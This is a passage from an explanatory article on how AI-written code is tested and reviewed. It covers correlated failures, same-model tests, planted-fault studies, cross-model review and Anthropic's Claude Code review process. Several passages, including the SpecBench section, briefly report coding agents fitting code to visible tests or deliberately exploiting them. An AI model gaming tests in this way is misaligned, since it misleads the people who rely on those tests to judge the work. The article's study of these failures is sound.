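The table shows these comparisons alongside the proportion of pairs in Ron and colleagues' experiment that failed on exactly the same inputs. For that study, the first row compares agent systems, most of which run models from a single company.

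| What varies | Pairs with identical failures (Ron and colleagues) | Share of voting gain realised by three programs (Nogueira and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Model or agent system | Same 15%, different 10% | Same 0.27, different 0.44 |
| Language | Same 11%, different 11% | Same 0.37, different 0.44 |
| Prompt | Not varied | Same 0.41, different 0.44 |

Changing the model helped most. For all twelve models, programs achieved more of the possible gain when grouped with other models' programs than with programs from the same model. With five programs from a single model, the share of the possible gain fell to 0.24, so more attempts by the same model did not make up for the lack of variety.

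Changing the language had a smaller effect in Nogueira and colleagues' experiment and no visible effect in Ron and colleagues'. This makes sense for the circle fault, a geometry mistake that a programmer can make as easily in Pascal as in Rust. But Ron and colleagues had only one program per combination of model and language, so they could not measure how much two attempts by the same model vary.

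The prompt had little effect on whether programs failed on the same inputs, even when it asked for an unconventional solution. It also had little effect on the code's structure. On a structural similarity scale from 0 to 1, C++ programs from the same model averaged 0.76 and programs from different models averaged 0.55, while using the same prompt raised similarity by only 0.02 to 0.03.

The choice of models also matters. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least overlap of any pair, with an average Z of 0.80, and groups of three drawn from them achieved 0.59 of the possible gain. Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-v2, two of the weaker models, had a Z of 2.40. Stronger models generally overlapped less with others, but repeated programs from one strong model still tended to fail together. Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models available, so it is unknown whether this pattern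 holds for those models.

No combination of models was more reliable than the best single model. GPT-OSS alone had a reliability of 0.98, while the most reliable pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97. Nogueira and colleagues therefore advise teams to measure their strongest model before paying for a group. The advice applies to voting, where two weaker programs can outvote a better one. When a team compares programs before release, a weaker model is still useful if it gets the right answer where the stronger one goes wrong.

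## What does a passing test show when the same model wrote the code and the tests?

A passing test shows that the program gave the answer the test expected, which is weak evidence of correctness if one model wrote both. Sion and April describe three ways in which such tests can mislead, and the refund function can illustrate all of them:

- The code and the tests can share a misreading, as when the model counted the 30 days from the order date in both.
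- The model can fit the code to tests it can see. If the shop supplies five sample claims as tests, the model may revise the function until those five come out right without implementing the rule behind them.
- The code can be right while the tests leave part of its behaviour unexamined. Suppose the function correctly counts from delivery, but every test uses a download, which arrives on the day of the order. If someone later changes the function to count from the order date, every test will still pass.

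These problems need different remedies. Somebody has to read the policy again to catch a misreading. Somebody has to run tests the generator has not seen to expose fitted code. Untested behaviour only needs more tests, which the same model could in principle write.

### Measuring whether tests would notice a fault

Mutation testing measures how well a set of tests detects faults. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change such as "<" in place of "≤", and runs the tests on every copy. If a test that passed on the original fails on a copy, the tests have caught that change. The mutation score is the share of copies caught, excluding those whose change doesn't affect what the program does. In the refund function, for example, "at most 30 days" and "fewer than 31 days" are the same rule when the program counts whole days, so no test could distinguish them.

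The model's two tests for the misread refund rule do well by this measure. One expects a refund on day 30 after the order, and the other expects a refusal on day 31. The first test fails if the tool changes the limit to 29 days, and the second fails if the tool changes it to 31. The second test also fails if the tool replaces the order date with the delivery date. That change corrects the program, but the failure still raises the tests' score.

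Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) conclude in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* that mutation testing does not apply when the aim is to find a fault already in the code. The method starts from tests that pass, so it excludes any test that has exposed the fault. For the case where the code is correct, they had eleven models write tests for 318 Java methods with known past bugs. Models with higher mutation scores also caught more of those bugs (a correlation of 0.86), but the correlation was weak among test suites from a single model. Mutation scores are therefore more useful for choosing a model than for judging one of its suites.

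### Forty-six planted faults

Sion and April compared a generator's own tests with those of a separate checker, and registered their protocol and two main hypotheses before the main experiment. They used three small Python services with ten requirements each. They wrote the first, which handles documents and payments, and had two other AI models, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Qwen 3.7-Plus, write the services for room booking and equipment loans. Each service had a reference implementation, a few visible tests, a hidden test suite and a set of planted faults. The 46 faults across the three services were each one local change to the reference implementation that the visible tests missed and the hidden tests caught.

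The generator, Claude Sonnet 5.5, received the specification and the visible tests, wrote the program and its own tests, and had up to five rounds to make everything pass. The main checker was the same model in a fresh session. It first wrote tests from the specification without seeing the program, and could not change them later. It then read the program, saw up to six mutations its tests had missed, and could add more tests. In other conditions, the checker went through only one of these phases, or GPT-5.5, from a different company, went through both. Sion and April ran each service five times.

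| Who wrote the tests | Documents | Booking | Loans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The generator | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% |
| Fresh session, specification only | 84.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 90.6% |
| Fresh session, specification and code | 91.4% | 96.5% | 93.3% | 93.7% |
| Fresh session, both phases | 92.9% | 100.0% | 93.3% | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5, both phases | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% |

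The percentages are the shares of planted faults that the tests caught. For the registered comparisons, Sion and April treated each fault as one observation and asked which set of tests caught it in more runs. The two-phase checker did better than the generator on 11 faults and worse on 1, with 34 ties (p = 0.006). It did better than GPT-5.5 on 13 faults and worse on none, with 33 ties.

The generator's tests and the checker differed on faults that involved interactions between requirements. In the documents service, for example, a client attaches a key to each payment so that a repeated request does not charge the customer twice. The key belongs to the user and must keep working after the user logs out and back in. The generator implemented this correctly every time but never tested it. Two planted faults tied information like this key to the login session. Over five runs, the generator's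 tests caught none of the ten instances of these faults, while the two-phase checker caught six. The generator's tests had a median mutation score of 95%, so a high score did not guarantee that they covered these interactions.

All the generated programs passed the hidden tests. Sion and April therefore observed only the problem of untested behaviour. They found no case where the code and tests shared a misreading, or where the code was fitted to the visible tests.

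This also limits what we can learn from the comparison with GPT-5.5. A different model is useful mainly because it may not share the generator's mistakes, but here the generator had made none in its code, so the experiment measured which model tests more thoroughly. GPT-5.5 used about 70,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) per run, compared with about 126,000 for the two-phase Sonnet checker. Sion and April acknowledge that comparing one pair of models cannot separate the effect of the provider from that of ability.

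The advantage over the generator is similarly hard to interpret, because the two-phase checker did extra work and saw which mutations it had missed. The checker that worked from the specification alone saw no mutations and still averaged 90.6%, but it too made a second, dedicated effort. Sion and April did not have the generator put the same effort into writing more tests in its original session, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the fresh context.

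### A broken harness and blocked releases

After the runs, Sion and April found that their harness, the program that runs the tests, called every test function without arguments. Many of the checkers' tests took their inputs from a list, and these crashed on every program, including the reference implementation. This defect accounted for 282 of the 323 checker tests that Sion and April had counted as invalid. False oracles, which are tests that expect the wrong result, made up between 0.7% and 2.3% of the checkers' tests.

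The detection results still held because Sion and April had excluded every test that failed on the reference implementation. When they ran the affected tests properly, the fresh session's lead became 11 faults to 0 over the generator and 10 to 0 over GPT-5.5.

The effect on release decisions was worse. If a team had blocked the release whenever any test failed, the two-phase checker would have stopped a correct program in 14 of the 15 runs. Repairing the harness reduced that to 8, which is still high for a checker with so few false oracles, because a single one is enough to block a release. If each of 100 tests has an independent 0.7% chance of being wrong, the suite will reject a correct program about half the time.

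Two of the 15 runs stayed blocked even after Sion and April removed all the tests that failed on the reference implementation. The remaining tests required the service to accept passwords made of characters that cannot be encoded. The specification neither requires nor forbids this, but the reference implementation happens to accept such passwords, so the tests looked valid. Checking tests against a reference implementation can therefore miss a false oracle when the test and the implementation share the same arbitrary choice.

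The invalid tests did not damage the programs. The generator received a report of each failure and could reject it. In one run it replied that the harness had called the test functions without their arguments, and it left its code unchanged. Sion and April discovered the defect through such replies. A team that saw only "blocked" would not have had that clue.

### Tests that the generator can see

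*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when agents build larger programs while working towards tests they can see. Its 30 tasks range from a parser with about 1,500 lines of code to an operating-system kernel with about 110,000. An agent receives a specification and a set of visible tests, most of which check one feature at a time. The researchers then run held-out tests that combine the same features, as the specification requires, and subtract the held-out pass rate from the visible pass rate.

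Nearly all the agents scored almost perfectly on the visible tests, but their scores on the held-out tests varied widely. On one database task, an agent wrote separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups. Each part passed its own tests, but the parts did not share information about the columns, so a query that used all three failed. The program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones.

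The gap grew with the size of the program. At the 90th percentile, the level that only one run in ten exceeds, it grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. (The paper's abstract gives 28 points and describes this as growth in the gap generally.) The largest gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000 lines. But size explains only about a fifth of the variation, and some small programs had features that were hard to combine.

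The researchers call this difference the "reward hacking gap", which suggests that agents exploited the tests, but in their classification deliberate exploits were rare and failures to make features work together were much more common. Many of these programs probably fell short because the task was hard and no visible test revealed the shortfall. The effect is the same for someone who relies on the visible tests, but the remedy may differ.

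Adding visible tests that combined features had mixed results. The gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, or about one of the task's 11 held-out tests. On a C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none reached zero. The models in this study included GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, both of which now have successors.

Human supervision did not remove the problem either. The researchers also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had developed under human guidance, using a well-known suite of more than 900 test programs during development. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Almost all the failures came from invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that calls a two-argument function with three arguments. The development suite contained only valid programs, so it could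 not reveal that the compiler accepted invalid ones. Half of the held-out tests came from that suite, so the gap would probably have been larger on entirely new tests.

In SpecBench, someone other than the agent wrote the visible tests. But an agent that writes its own tests can see all of them and may also change them. For this reason, Sion and April's checker keeps its tests secret. When a test fails, the checker sends the generator the input that caused the failure, the program's behavior and the requirement it broke, but not the test itself.

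### What the code does or what it should do

Many test-generation tools give the model the finished code and ask it to write tests. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) reviews 20 approaches to generating expected answers, 75% of which include the program in the prompt. Tools also commonly repair or discard any test that fails on the current code. The survey *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) points out that this can remove tests that have found a defect.

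Zhao, Zhou and Cohen give the example of a Java library function that compares two pieces of text. It should treat "abc" as equal to "abc" even if the program stores the two in different ways, but a faulty version does not. With the same prompt, the same model wrote a test that expects "equal" when given the correct version and one that expects "not equal" when given the faulty version.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this happens. They planted small faults in the code from 145 accepted changes to the open-source projects SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and kept only the faults that the project's own tests missed but some other test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests from the faulty code and a record of what had changed, and the researchers ran each test on both the faulty and the correct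 version.

| On the faulty code | On the correct code | What the test does | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | Reveals the fault | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes | Fails | Enforces the fault | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Passes | Passes | Makes no distinction | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails | Fails | Rejects both versions | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Tests that enforce a fault, called false oracles, were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as tests that reveal one. An ordinary tool would discard every test that fails on the current code, including all those that reveal the fault. Of the tests it would keep, 11% to 29% enforce the fault, depending on the project.

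The researchers also followed these tests through later versions of the projects, planting the same fault in each version. By the end, 83% to 91% of the tests still passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Most of the others no longer did because a developer had rewritten the code that contained the fault. Planted faults are small edits, so the proportions may differ for models' own mistakes.

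In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five models solve short Python problems and kept one faulty program per problem, choosing faults that are hard to detect. A model then wrote tests, which counted as detecting the fault only if at least one failed on the faulty program and passed on the correct one. The models detected about 14% of the faults when the conversation already contained the faulty code, and about 25% in a fresh session with only the task description. All five did better in the fresh session, by 8 to 18 percentage points.

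Detection was only about 2 points higher when the models had both the description and the code than when they had the code alone, and 13 points lower than when they had the description alone. The models evidently relied on the code once they had it. Asking them to reason step by step, or to check their tests afterwards, did not remove the disadvantage.

The tests that the models wrote from the description alone detected more faults than the other tests, although there were no more of them and they covered about as much of the code. In many cases they also triggered the faulty behaviour less frequently. This suggests that the improvement came from better expected answers, not better inputs.

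The tests still missed three quarters of the faults. A fresh session keeps the code from influencing the tests, but the model may misread the description in the same way again or fail to think of an input that would expose the fault. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) similarly reports that test suites detected at most about 30% of the faults in model-written code, even with explicit specifications and inputs that trigger the faults.

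### Checks that reject correct programs

A checker can catch more faults by being stricter, so a fair measurement must also count the correct programs it rejects. *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures both, using 291 requirements from 13 open-source Python projects. For each requirement, an agent received the project and a reference implementation, then wrote checks and the inputs to run them on. The agent was told to follow the requirement but was not told whether the reference implementation met it.

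The researchers ran the checks on a correct program, a program that broke the requirement, and at least one alternative that met the requirement but differed elsewhere. They called a set of checks faithful if it rejected only the program that broke the requirement.

| Agent and model | Caught the violation | Raised a false alarm | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6-sol | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% |
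| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.3 | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% |

No agent wrote faithful checks for more than 63% of the requirements. False alarms contributed to between 42% and 60% of each agent's failures. GPT-5.6-sol caught the most violations, but GLM-5.3 was slightly more faithful because it raised fewer false alarms.

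Some of these false alarms would not block a good release. The researchers built each alternative program by breaking a neighbouring requirement, so a check that rejects one has gone beyond its own requirement but has still rejected a faulty program. On a subset of 100 tasks, the agents raised false alarms on 12% to 23%, but rejected the fully correct program on only 0% to 15%. The checks therefore look less harmful as a release gate, though they would still mislead a developer about what is wrong.

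Poor inputs explain only some of the missed violations. The researchers replaced the agents' inputs with ones known to expose the fault and ran the checks again. The checks then caught about two thirds of the violations that GPT-5.6-sol had missed and half of those that GLM-5.3 had missed, but only about a quarter of those that the other two agents had missed.

On the same 100 tasks, the researchers then gave the agents the faulty program as the reference implementation. The share of faithful checks fell by 19 to 31 percentage points, and the agents rejected the correct program on 12% to 41% of tasks. When an agent's checks disagreed with the reference, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 nearly always blamed the checks, while GPT-5.6-sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly always blamed the program. Claude Opus 5's detection rate fell from 66% to 33%. GPT-5.6-sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected almost as many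 violations as before, but their checks often enforced conditions that were not in the requirement.

### Before the code or after it?

Konstantinou and colleagues' results favour writing tests before seeing the code, but their study included only faulty programs. In Sion and April's experiment, where the generator's programs were all correct, the checker that saw the code from the start caught slightly more planted faults than the one that worked only from the specification (93.7% compared with 90.6%), but it also saw which planted faults its tests had missed. Seeing the code can help a tester decide what to test when the code is correct, but it can lead the tester to accept a wrong answer when the code is faulty, and the tester doesn't know in advance which kind of code it has.

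A team gets much of both benefits by writing some tests first and keeping them unchanged. In the two-phase condition, the tests written from the specification alone caught 27 instances of planted faults that the later tests missed, the later tests caught 7 that the earlier ones missed, and both sets caught another 186. The comparison favours the earlier tests, because the checker already had them when it wrote the later ones and was only trying to fill gaps.

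Starting from the specification also helps reveal where it is unclear. Sion and April had deliberately left five questions open in the documents service. The same-model checkers that began without the code raised two of them in most runs, including whether a payment key may be empty. Neither the generator nor the checker that saw the code from the start ever raised these questions. A program has to do something with an empty key, so a tester who reads the code first may take that behaviour as the answer. GPT-5.5 also began without the code but did not raise the questions, so starting from the specification does not guarantee that a checker will notice an ambiguity.

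Tests that a model writes after seeing the code need expected answers from the specification too. Otherwise the model can use the code to find a neglected case and then copy the code's wrong answer into the test. When a test fails, the team should compare both the test and the program with the specification before changing either. If the specification doesn't settle the question, as with the unencodable passwords, the people responsible for the requirement have to decide.

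## Does a fresh session or a different model make a better reviewer?

Neither a fresh session nor a different model clearly makes a better reviewer on its own. In the largest experiment on the question, a second review by another company's model found more new errors than a second review by the same model, but the other model may have been a better reviewer. A fresh session by itself made little difference.

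A code reviewer reads a program and reports defects. It needs some idea of what the program should do but, unlike a test, doesn't need an expected output for each input. There are three main views about what helps an AI reviewer notice another model's mistakes.

One view is that a clean context matters most. A model that reviews code in the same conversation where it wrote it still has its own explanations in its context, and tends to defend them. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) recalls making this argument in an earlier report, in which the same model did better in a fresh session.

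UT Austin's *Models should verify each other* also recommends keeping the generator's diagnosis out of the review, but it adds that the reviewer should come from a different model family, because a fresh session of the same model would still have its family's blind spots. In the paper's procedure, the reviewer can read the code but not change it. The generator answers every finding with a change or with evidence, and a person settles any serious disagreement that remains after a fixed number of rounds.

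Zietsman (2026) argues in *The Specification as Quality Gate* that neither a fresh session nor a different model is enough without an external specification. A reviewer that sees only the refund function finds a rule that allows refunds for 30 days after the order. Many shops have that rule, so nothing in the code looks wrong, even to a model from another company. Zietsman therefore wants the policy written as executable scenarios. One could be the claim of 5 April, which the policy allows but the code based on the misreading rejects. If the code fails a scenario, the build stops. AI review would then cover only what scenarios can't express, such as problems with the program's structure.

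### Nine hundred reviews

Song compared reviewers on 30 artefacts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. According to Song's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them all and then planted five errors in each, in separate sessions. Claude and three outside models reviewed them under ten conditions. Each artefact received three reviews per condition, for a total of 900. A program counted a planted error as found if a reviewer's finding matched the error's location or enough of its wording.

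The table gives the F1 score for each condition. F1 combines the share of planted errors the reviewer found with the share of its findings that matched a planted error, so a reviewer can't score well by reporting everything. The request is the prompt Claude was given to produce the artefact.

| Reviewer | Without the request | With the request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.1% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.0% | 26.8% |
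| Claude, fresh session | 28.6% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.0% | 24.0% |
| Claude, original conversation | – | 27.1% |
| Claude, original conversation, second pass | – | 21.7% |

In the second pass, Song told the model that it might have missed something and asked it to check again. Only this pass differed significantly from the fresh Claude session without the request. GPT-5.4's lead over the fresh session could be due to chance.

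Song then looked at what a second review adds. One fresh Claude session found 56 of the 150 errors. Adding another fresh session raised the total to 64 (42.7%), while adding a GPT-5.4 review instead raised it to 85 (56.7%). The difference of 14 percentage points is statistically significant (p = 0.006).

But two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair. On the 29 artefacts where Song could compare them, they found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.18). A single GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude sessions together. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the gain came from using a different model and how much from using a better one.

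A different model does not always make a better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored no higher than Claude did on Claude's own work. In Sion and April's experiment, the outside model caught fewer planted faults than a fresh session of the generator's model.

Claude and GPT-5.4 also missed many of the same errors. Both missed 65 errors, compared with about 54 expected from their individual miss rates if their misses had been independent. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share of errors found only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

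The results for code alone were less favourable to outside models. On the ten Python artefacts, the fresh Claude session had an F1 of 40.7%, and GPT-5.4 with the request had 37.2%. GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the planted errors, but a larger share of its findings matched no planted error. Some of those unmatched findings may have been real defects, because Song counted any defect already in the code as a false alarm. On the tutorials, though, all six outside-model conditions scored higher than all four Claude conditions.

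A different model also makes different mistakes. Song attributed 187 of the outside models' 1,995 false alarms to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In 136 of these, the reviewer flagged a feature or tool associated with the generator as nonexistent. Song classified the false alarms by keyword and did not validate the classification.

### Doubtful records and planted errors

Song is the study's only author, and the earlier reports had not been peer reviewed. Before this analysis, Song audited all 900 records and found that the files for the Claude reviews contain no raw model output, because another session had transcribed the results. In one run of reviews from the original conversation, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files. Song couldn't confirm that these findings were unedited model output and excluded the run, along with 14 failed calls to outside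 models.

Excluding the doubtful run weakens the argument for clean contexts. With that run included, the fresh session's F1 was 4.1 points higher than the original conversation's. Excluding it reduces the lead to 1.5 points, which is not significant. The earlier report had based its significant result on only one of the three runs.

Song treats the remaining Claude records as unverified, and the comparison between mixed and same-model pairs depends on them. Claude's three fresh runs also varied widely, finding 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the main comparison uses the best of them. This variation doesn't seem to change which kind of pair did better, since even the weakest mixed pair found more errors (44.7%) than the strongest Claude pair (42.7%). However, the script may have undercounted Claude's findings, because it looked for Korean keywords and Claude wrote 20 of its 30 reviews in English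 in the run with 56 errors.

The experiment is also a weak test of both ideas because Claude planted the errors on purpose. The original conversation contained no mistaken reasoning behind them, so starting a fresh session removed little that could have misled the reviewer. A fresh session did help in Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment, where models had made the errors unintentionally, though those models were writing tests, not reviews.

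Planted errors also can't show whether Claude overlooks its own unintentional ones. Ghanem's coincident-failure ratio compares the miss rates for these two kinds of error, but Song measured only the rate for planted errors.

### Correlated errors and self-preference

Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. Song reports that when two models on one leaderboard both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, which suggests that switching to the best model from another company may not add much independence.

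Shared training and task difficulty could both be responsible, as with programs that fail together. The pattern may not carry over to code, because the stronger models in Nogueira and colleagues' experiment generally overlapped less with the others.

It may not carry over to review either, where the model has to notice a defect without a list of options. Song found less overlap between different models than between sessions of the same model. Of the findings that matched a planted error in either of two fresh Claude sessions, 52% appeared in both. The figure was 46% for Claude and GPT-5.4, and 37% for Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The figure for Flash is probably lower partly because it found so few errors.

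A model might also judge code more leniently because it wrote the code. This differs from a shared blind spot, since the model might recognise the same fault in code written by someone else. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that language models used as evaluators recognise and favour their own output. Self-preference is therefore a reasonable worry for code review, but the evidence on code is thin.

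Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues looked for the effect in code (*Helping LLMs improve code generation using feedback from testing and static analysis*, 2026). Four open models (Llama 3 in two sizes, Gemma 7B and Mixtral 8x7B) wrote C programs for 100 simple tasks. The share of programs that passed the tests ranged from 46% to 65% across the models. Each model then judged its own programs and those of the other three.

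The researchers found no evidence of self-preference. However, the models were very poor at detecting errors, and some leaned heavily towards one verdict regardless of the program. A model that approves or rejects nearly everything has little room to favour its own work. All four models are also far weaker than those companies now use for review, so the result is weak evidence about current practice.

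The same models repaired 59% of the incorrect programs once the researchers told them which tests had failed. They could often fix errors they had missed, which supports Zietsman's emphasis on information from outside the model.

### When the code does not reveal the rule

Zietsman tested the argument about specifications with three small experiments. Each experiment used five Python functions with one planted bug apiece. Each reviewer examined every function five times without a specification. Zietsman also ran scenarios written to expose each bug.

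In the first experiment, Claude found all five bugs every time. They were familiar mistakes, such as an error in the leap-year rule, that a competent reader can recognise without a specification.

The second experiment used rules from particular trades. At first the functions' descriptions stated the correct rule, so the reviewer could compare the code with it. Zietsman noticed that these descriptions were specifications and replaced them with neutral ones. Claude still found three of the bugs in every review and a fourth in four out of five reviews, but it never found the fifth. The function with the fifth bug used a straight line to estimate interest rates between two known points, but bond traders use a logarithmic method. Claude questioned whether the data were sorted and declared the code correct.

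For the third experiment, Zietsman used four reviewers. Amazon Q ran on a modified Claude model, so only three model families took part.

| What the bug gets wrong | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel reserve for aircraft | 0/5 | 0/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 |
| Start of the gas-trading day | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 2/5 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Check digit in a ship's number | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 |
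| Electricity charges | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |

The fuel bug swapped the reserves for jet and piston aircraft, giving jets 45 minutes instead of 30. All five of Claude's reviews described the swapped values as the official ones. Gemini applied the correct rule and caught the bug each time, but Codex missed it, so changing the model helped only if the team happened to pick Gemini. No reviewer caught the error in the medical codes, because none applied the rule that certain codes for external causes can't be the principal diagnosis.

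These results support a narrower claim than Zietsman's. A reviewer without a specification can check the code against general knowledge as well as against itself. In the third experiment, that knowledge was enough to catch the bug in 57 of 100 reviews. A violation of a company's private refund policy is harder to catch, because no model could have learned the policy from published text.

The scenarios caught every bug in all three experiments, but this shows little about how well specifications work in practice. Zietsman knew where the bugs were when the scenarios were written, and acknowledges that this gave the scenarios an unfair advantage. If a model had written the scenarios from a misreading of the rule, they would have been false oracles.

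The experiments also never deliberately gave the reviewers the specification, so the results can't show whether the specification must be written as runnable scenarios. Some evidence suggests prose is not enough. Zietsman cites Jin and Chen's 2025 finding that language models often misjudge whether code meets requirements written in ordinary language, and that more elaborate prompts made this worse.

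### How the Claude Code team reviews changes

Anthropic uses its own model at almost every stage of review for Claude Code, its coding agent. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, says Claude writes about 90% of the product's code. The team wants most pull requests (proposed changes to the code) to merge with at most one person involved, who may be the author, without increasing incidents or reverted changes.

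@IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*, a Japanese summary of Anthropic's account, gives further details of the process:

1. Before opening a pull request, Claude runs the tests and the build. A second agent then reviews the change in a fresh context.
2. Conventional automated checks run on every pull request and block it if they fail.
3. Several Claude agents search for bugs in parallel, and other agents vote on each finding. Those with enough votes go to the author, who must fix each one or explain why no fix is needed. A separate security review can also block the change.
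4. A classifier rates the risk. Low-risk changes, such as edits to documentation, need no human approval. Ordinary product changes need one person's approval, and the riskiest need two.
5. Anthropic's employees use new features before the public does, and the team can quickly switch off or revert a faulty change.

The process relies on clean contexts, but it also uses checks that don't depend on a model's judgement, such as the compiler. People decide on the riskier changes. The reviewing agents compare each change with the rest of the code and with the purpose stated in the pull request. If Claude also wrote that statement, the reviewer may find the same misreading of the task in both the statement and the code.

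Voting helps remove false alarms, but it can't recover an error that no agent reported. It could also discard a correct finding that most agents fail to recognise. Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025), whose work Zietsman summarises, found that models voting on candidate programs can discard a correct one in the same way.

The team also found that repeated review can take many rounds. One pull request went through more than fifty overnight, a case that InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) also reports. According to @IT, about 59% of the code that the reviewer kept flagging had been there since the first round, so the reviewer was finding old bugs a few at a time. After the team changed its rules for repeat reviews, the share of internal pull requests that passed after one round rose from 65% to 78%.

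To measure the reviewer, the team collects pull requests that caused incidents or had to be reverted. Engineers who know the code confirm each bug and its location, and the reviewer runs on this collection every day. Before the team lets more changes merge without a person involved, it wants an automatic control that makes approval stricter when reverts or incidents increase. It did not yet have one when it published the account.

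### What fewer reverts can show

From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. A revert usually reflects a problem that someone noticed outside the review, so these figures suggest that quality did not collapse as the volume of changes grew.

Wang's figures don't show that the number of faulty changes fell. Suppose the team merged 1,000 changes in June and reverted 50, or 5%. If it merged 2,000 in September and reverted 60, or 3%, the share reverted fell by 40% but the number of reverts rose. Wang gives neither the underlying counts nor the exact changes, so the number may have risen or fallen.

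The share can also fall for reasons unrelated to review. It would fall if changes became smaller or safer, or if the team repaired faults with another change or switched features off instead of reverting. The September changes had also had less time to cause trouble when the team published its figures in mid-October, and the figures don't include faults that nobody has noticed.

The team also reports no comparison with another company's model, so the figures can't show whether one would have caught more. The blogger paddo (2026) makes this criticism in *Claude Reviewing Claude* and offers a count from personal logs. Another model reviewed a change after Claude had in 51 cases, and it found a serious bug in 29 of them. But 12 of the 29 came from a single pull request, some of the bugs may have entered the code between the two reviews, and Claude decided which findings were valid.

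The count also doesn't include a second Claude review for comparison, which would probably have found some of the missed bugs. Claude kept finding old bugs during the fifty rounds, and Song's fresh sessions often found different errors from one another.

Comparing models on Anthropic's collection of past failures could put Claude at an unfair disadvantage. The collection contains real bugs with confirmed locations, but any bug added after Claude reviewed the code is one that Claude missed. Another model could therefore find more of these bugs than Claude did the first time, even if it were no better overall. For a fair comparison, the team would need to give both models the same changes, which neither had reviewed before, and then wait to see which changes failed.

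## How can generated code be tested when nobody knows the right answer in advance?

Testers can check a program without knowing the right answer if they know something that must be true of every right answer. For example, two correct programs for the same task must agree, and a sorted list must be in order. Testers can then try millions of random inputs without working out the expected answer for each. But a person or tool still has to define what "correct" means, and may make the same error as the code generator.

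### Comparing programs, checking rules and changing inputs

Differential testing runs two or more programs on the same input and compares their outputs. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) explains that different outputs mean at least one program is wrong, provided that the programs implement the same specification, the input is valid and nothing in the programs is random.

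Suppose the shop has two refund functions, one counting from delivery and the other from the order date. The claim of 5 April comes within 30 days of delivery but not of the order, so the first function grants the refund and the second refuses it. The tester then has to check the policy to find out which function is wrong. If both functions count from the order date, they give the same result on every claim and the comparison finds nothing. The method checks each program only against the other, so it misses any error that gives both the same output.

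Property-based testing checks that a program's output obeys a rule on many random inputs. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on AI-generated code, gives the example of a sorting function. The test generates random lists of whole numbers and checks that no number in the output is larger than the next. A function that always returns an empty list would pass this test, so the tester also has to check that the output contains the same numbers as the input. Together, the two rules define sorting completely.

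Business rules are often harder to capture. "Once a claim is too late, it stays too late" holds for both the refund policy and the misread version, so testing it would not reveal the fault. Testing "Any claim within 30 days of delivery succeeds" would, provided that the random orders include parcels and not just downloads. Whoever writes the rule decides what "correct" means, so the method misses every error that the rule permits. According to *The Specification Spectrum*, Anthropic now encourages agents to do property-based testing, but if the agent that misread the policy also writes the rule, the rule will probably permit the misreading.

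Metamorphic testing changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. *Finding Compiler Bugs by Removing Dead Code*, a post on compiler researcher John Regehr's blog, describes it as a way around the need for an oracle. In the refund case, a tester could move the order date while keeping the delivery and claim dates fixed, which should never change the decision. The faulty function counts days from the order date, so it refuses the 5 April claim when the order date is 1 March (35 days) but grants it when the order date is 8 March (28 days). The different answers expose the fault without the tester having to work out whether this customer deserves a refund.

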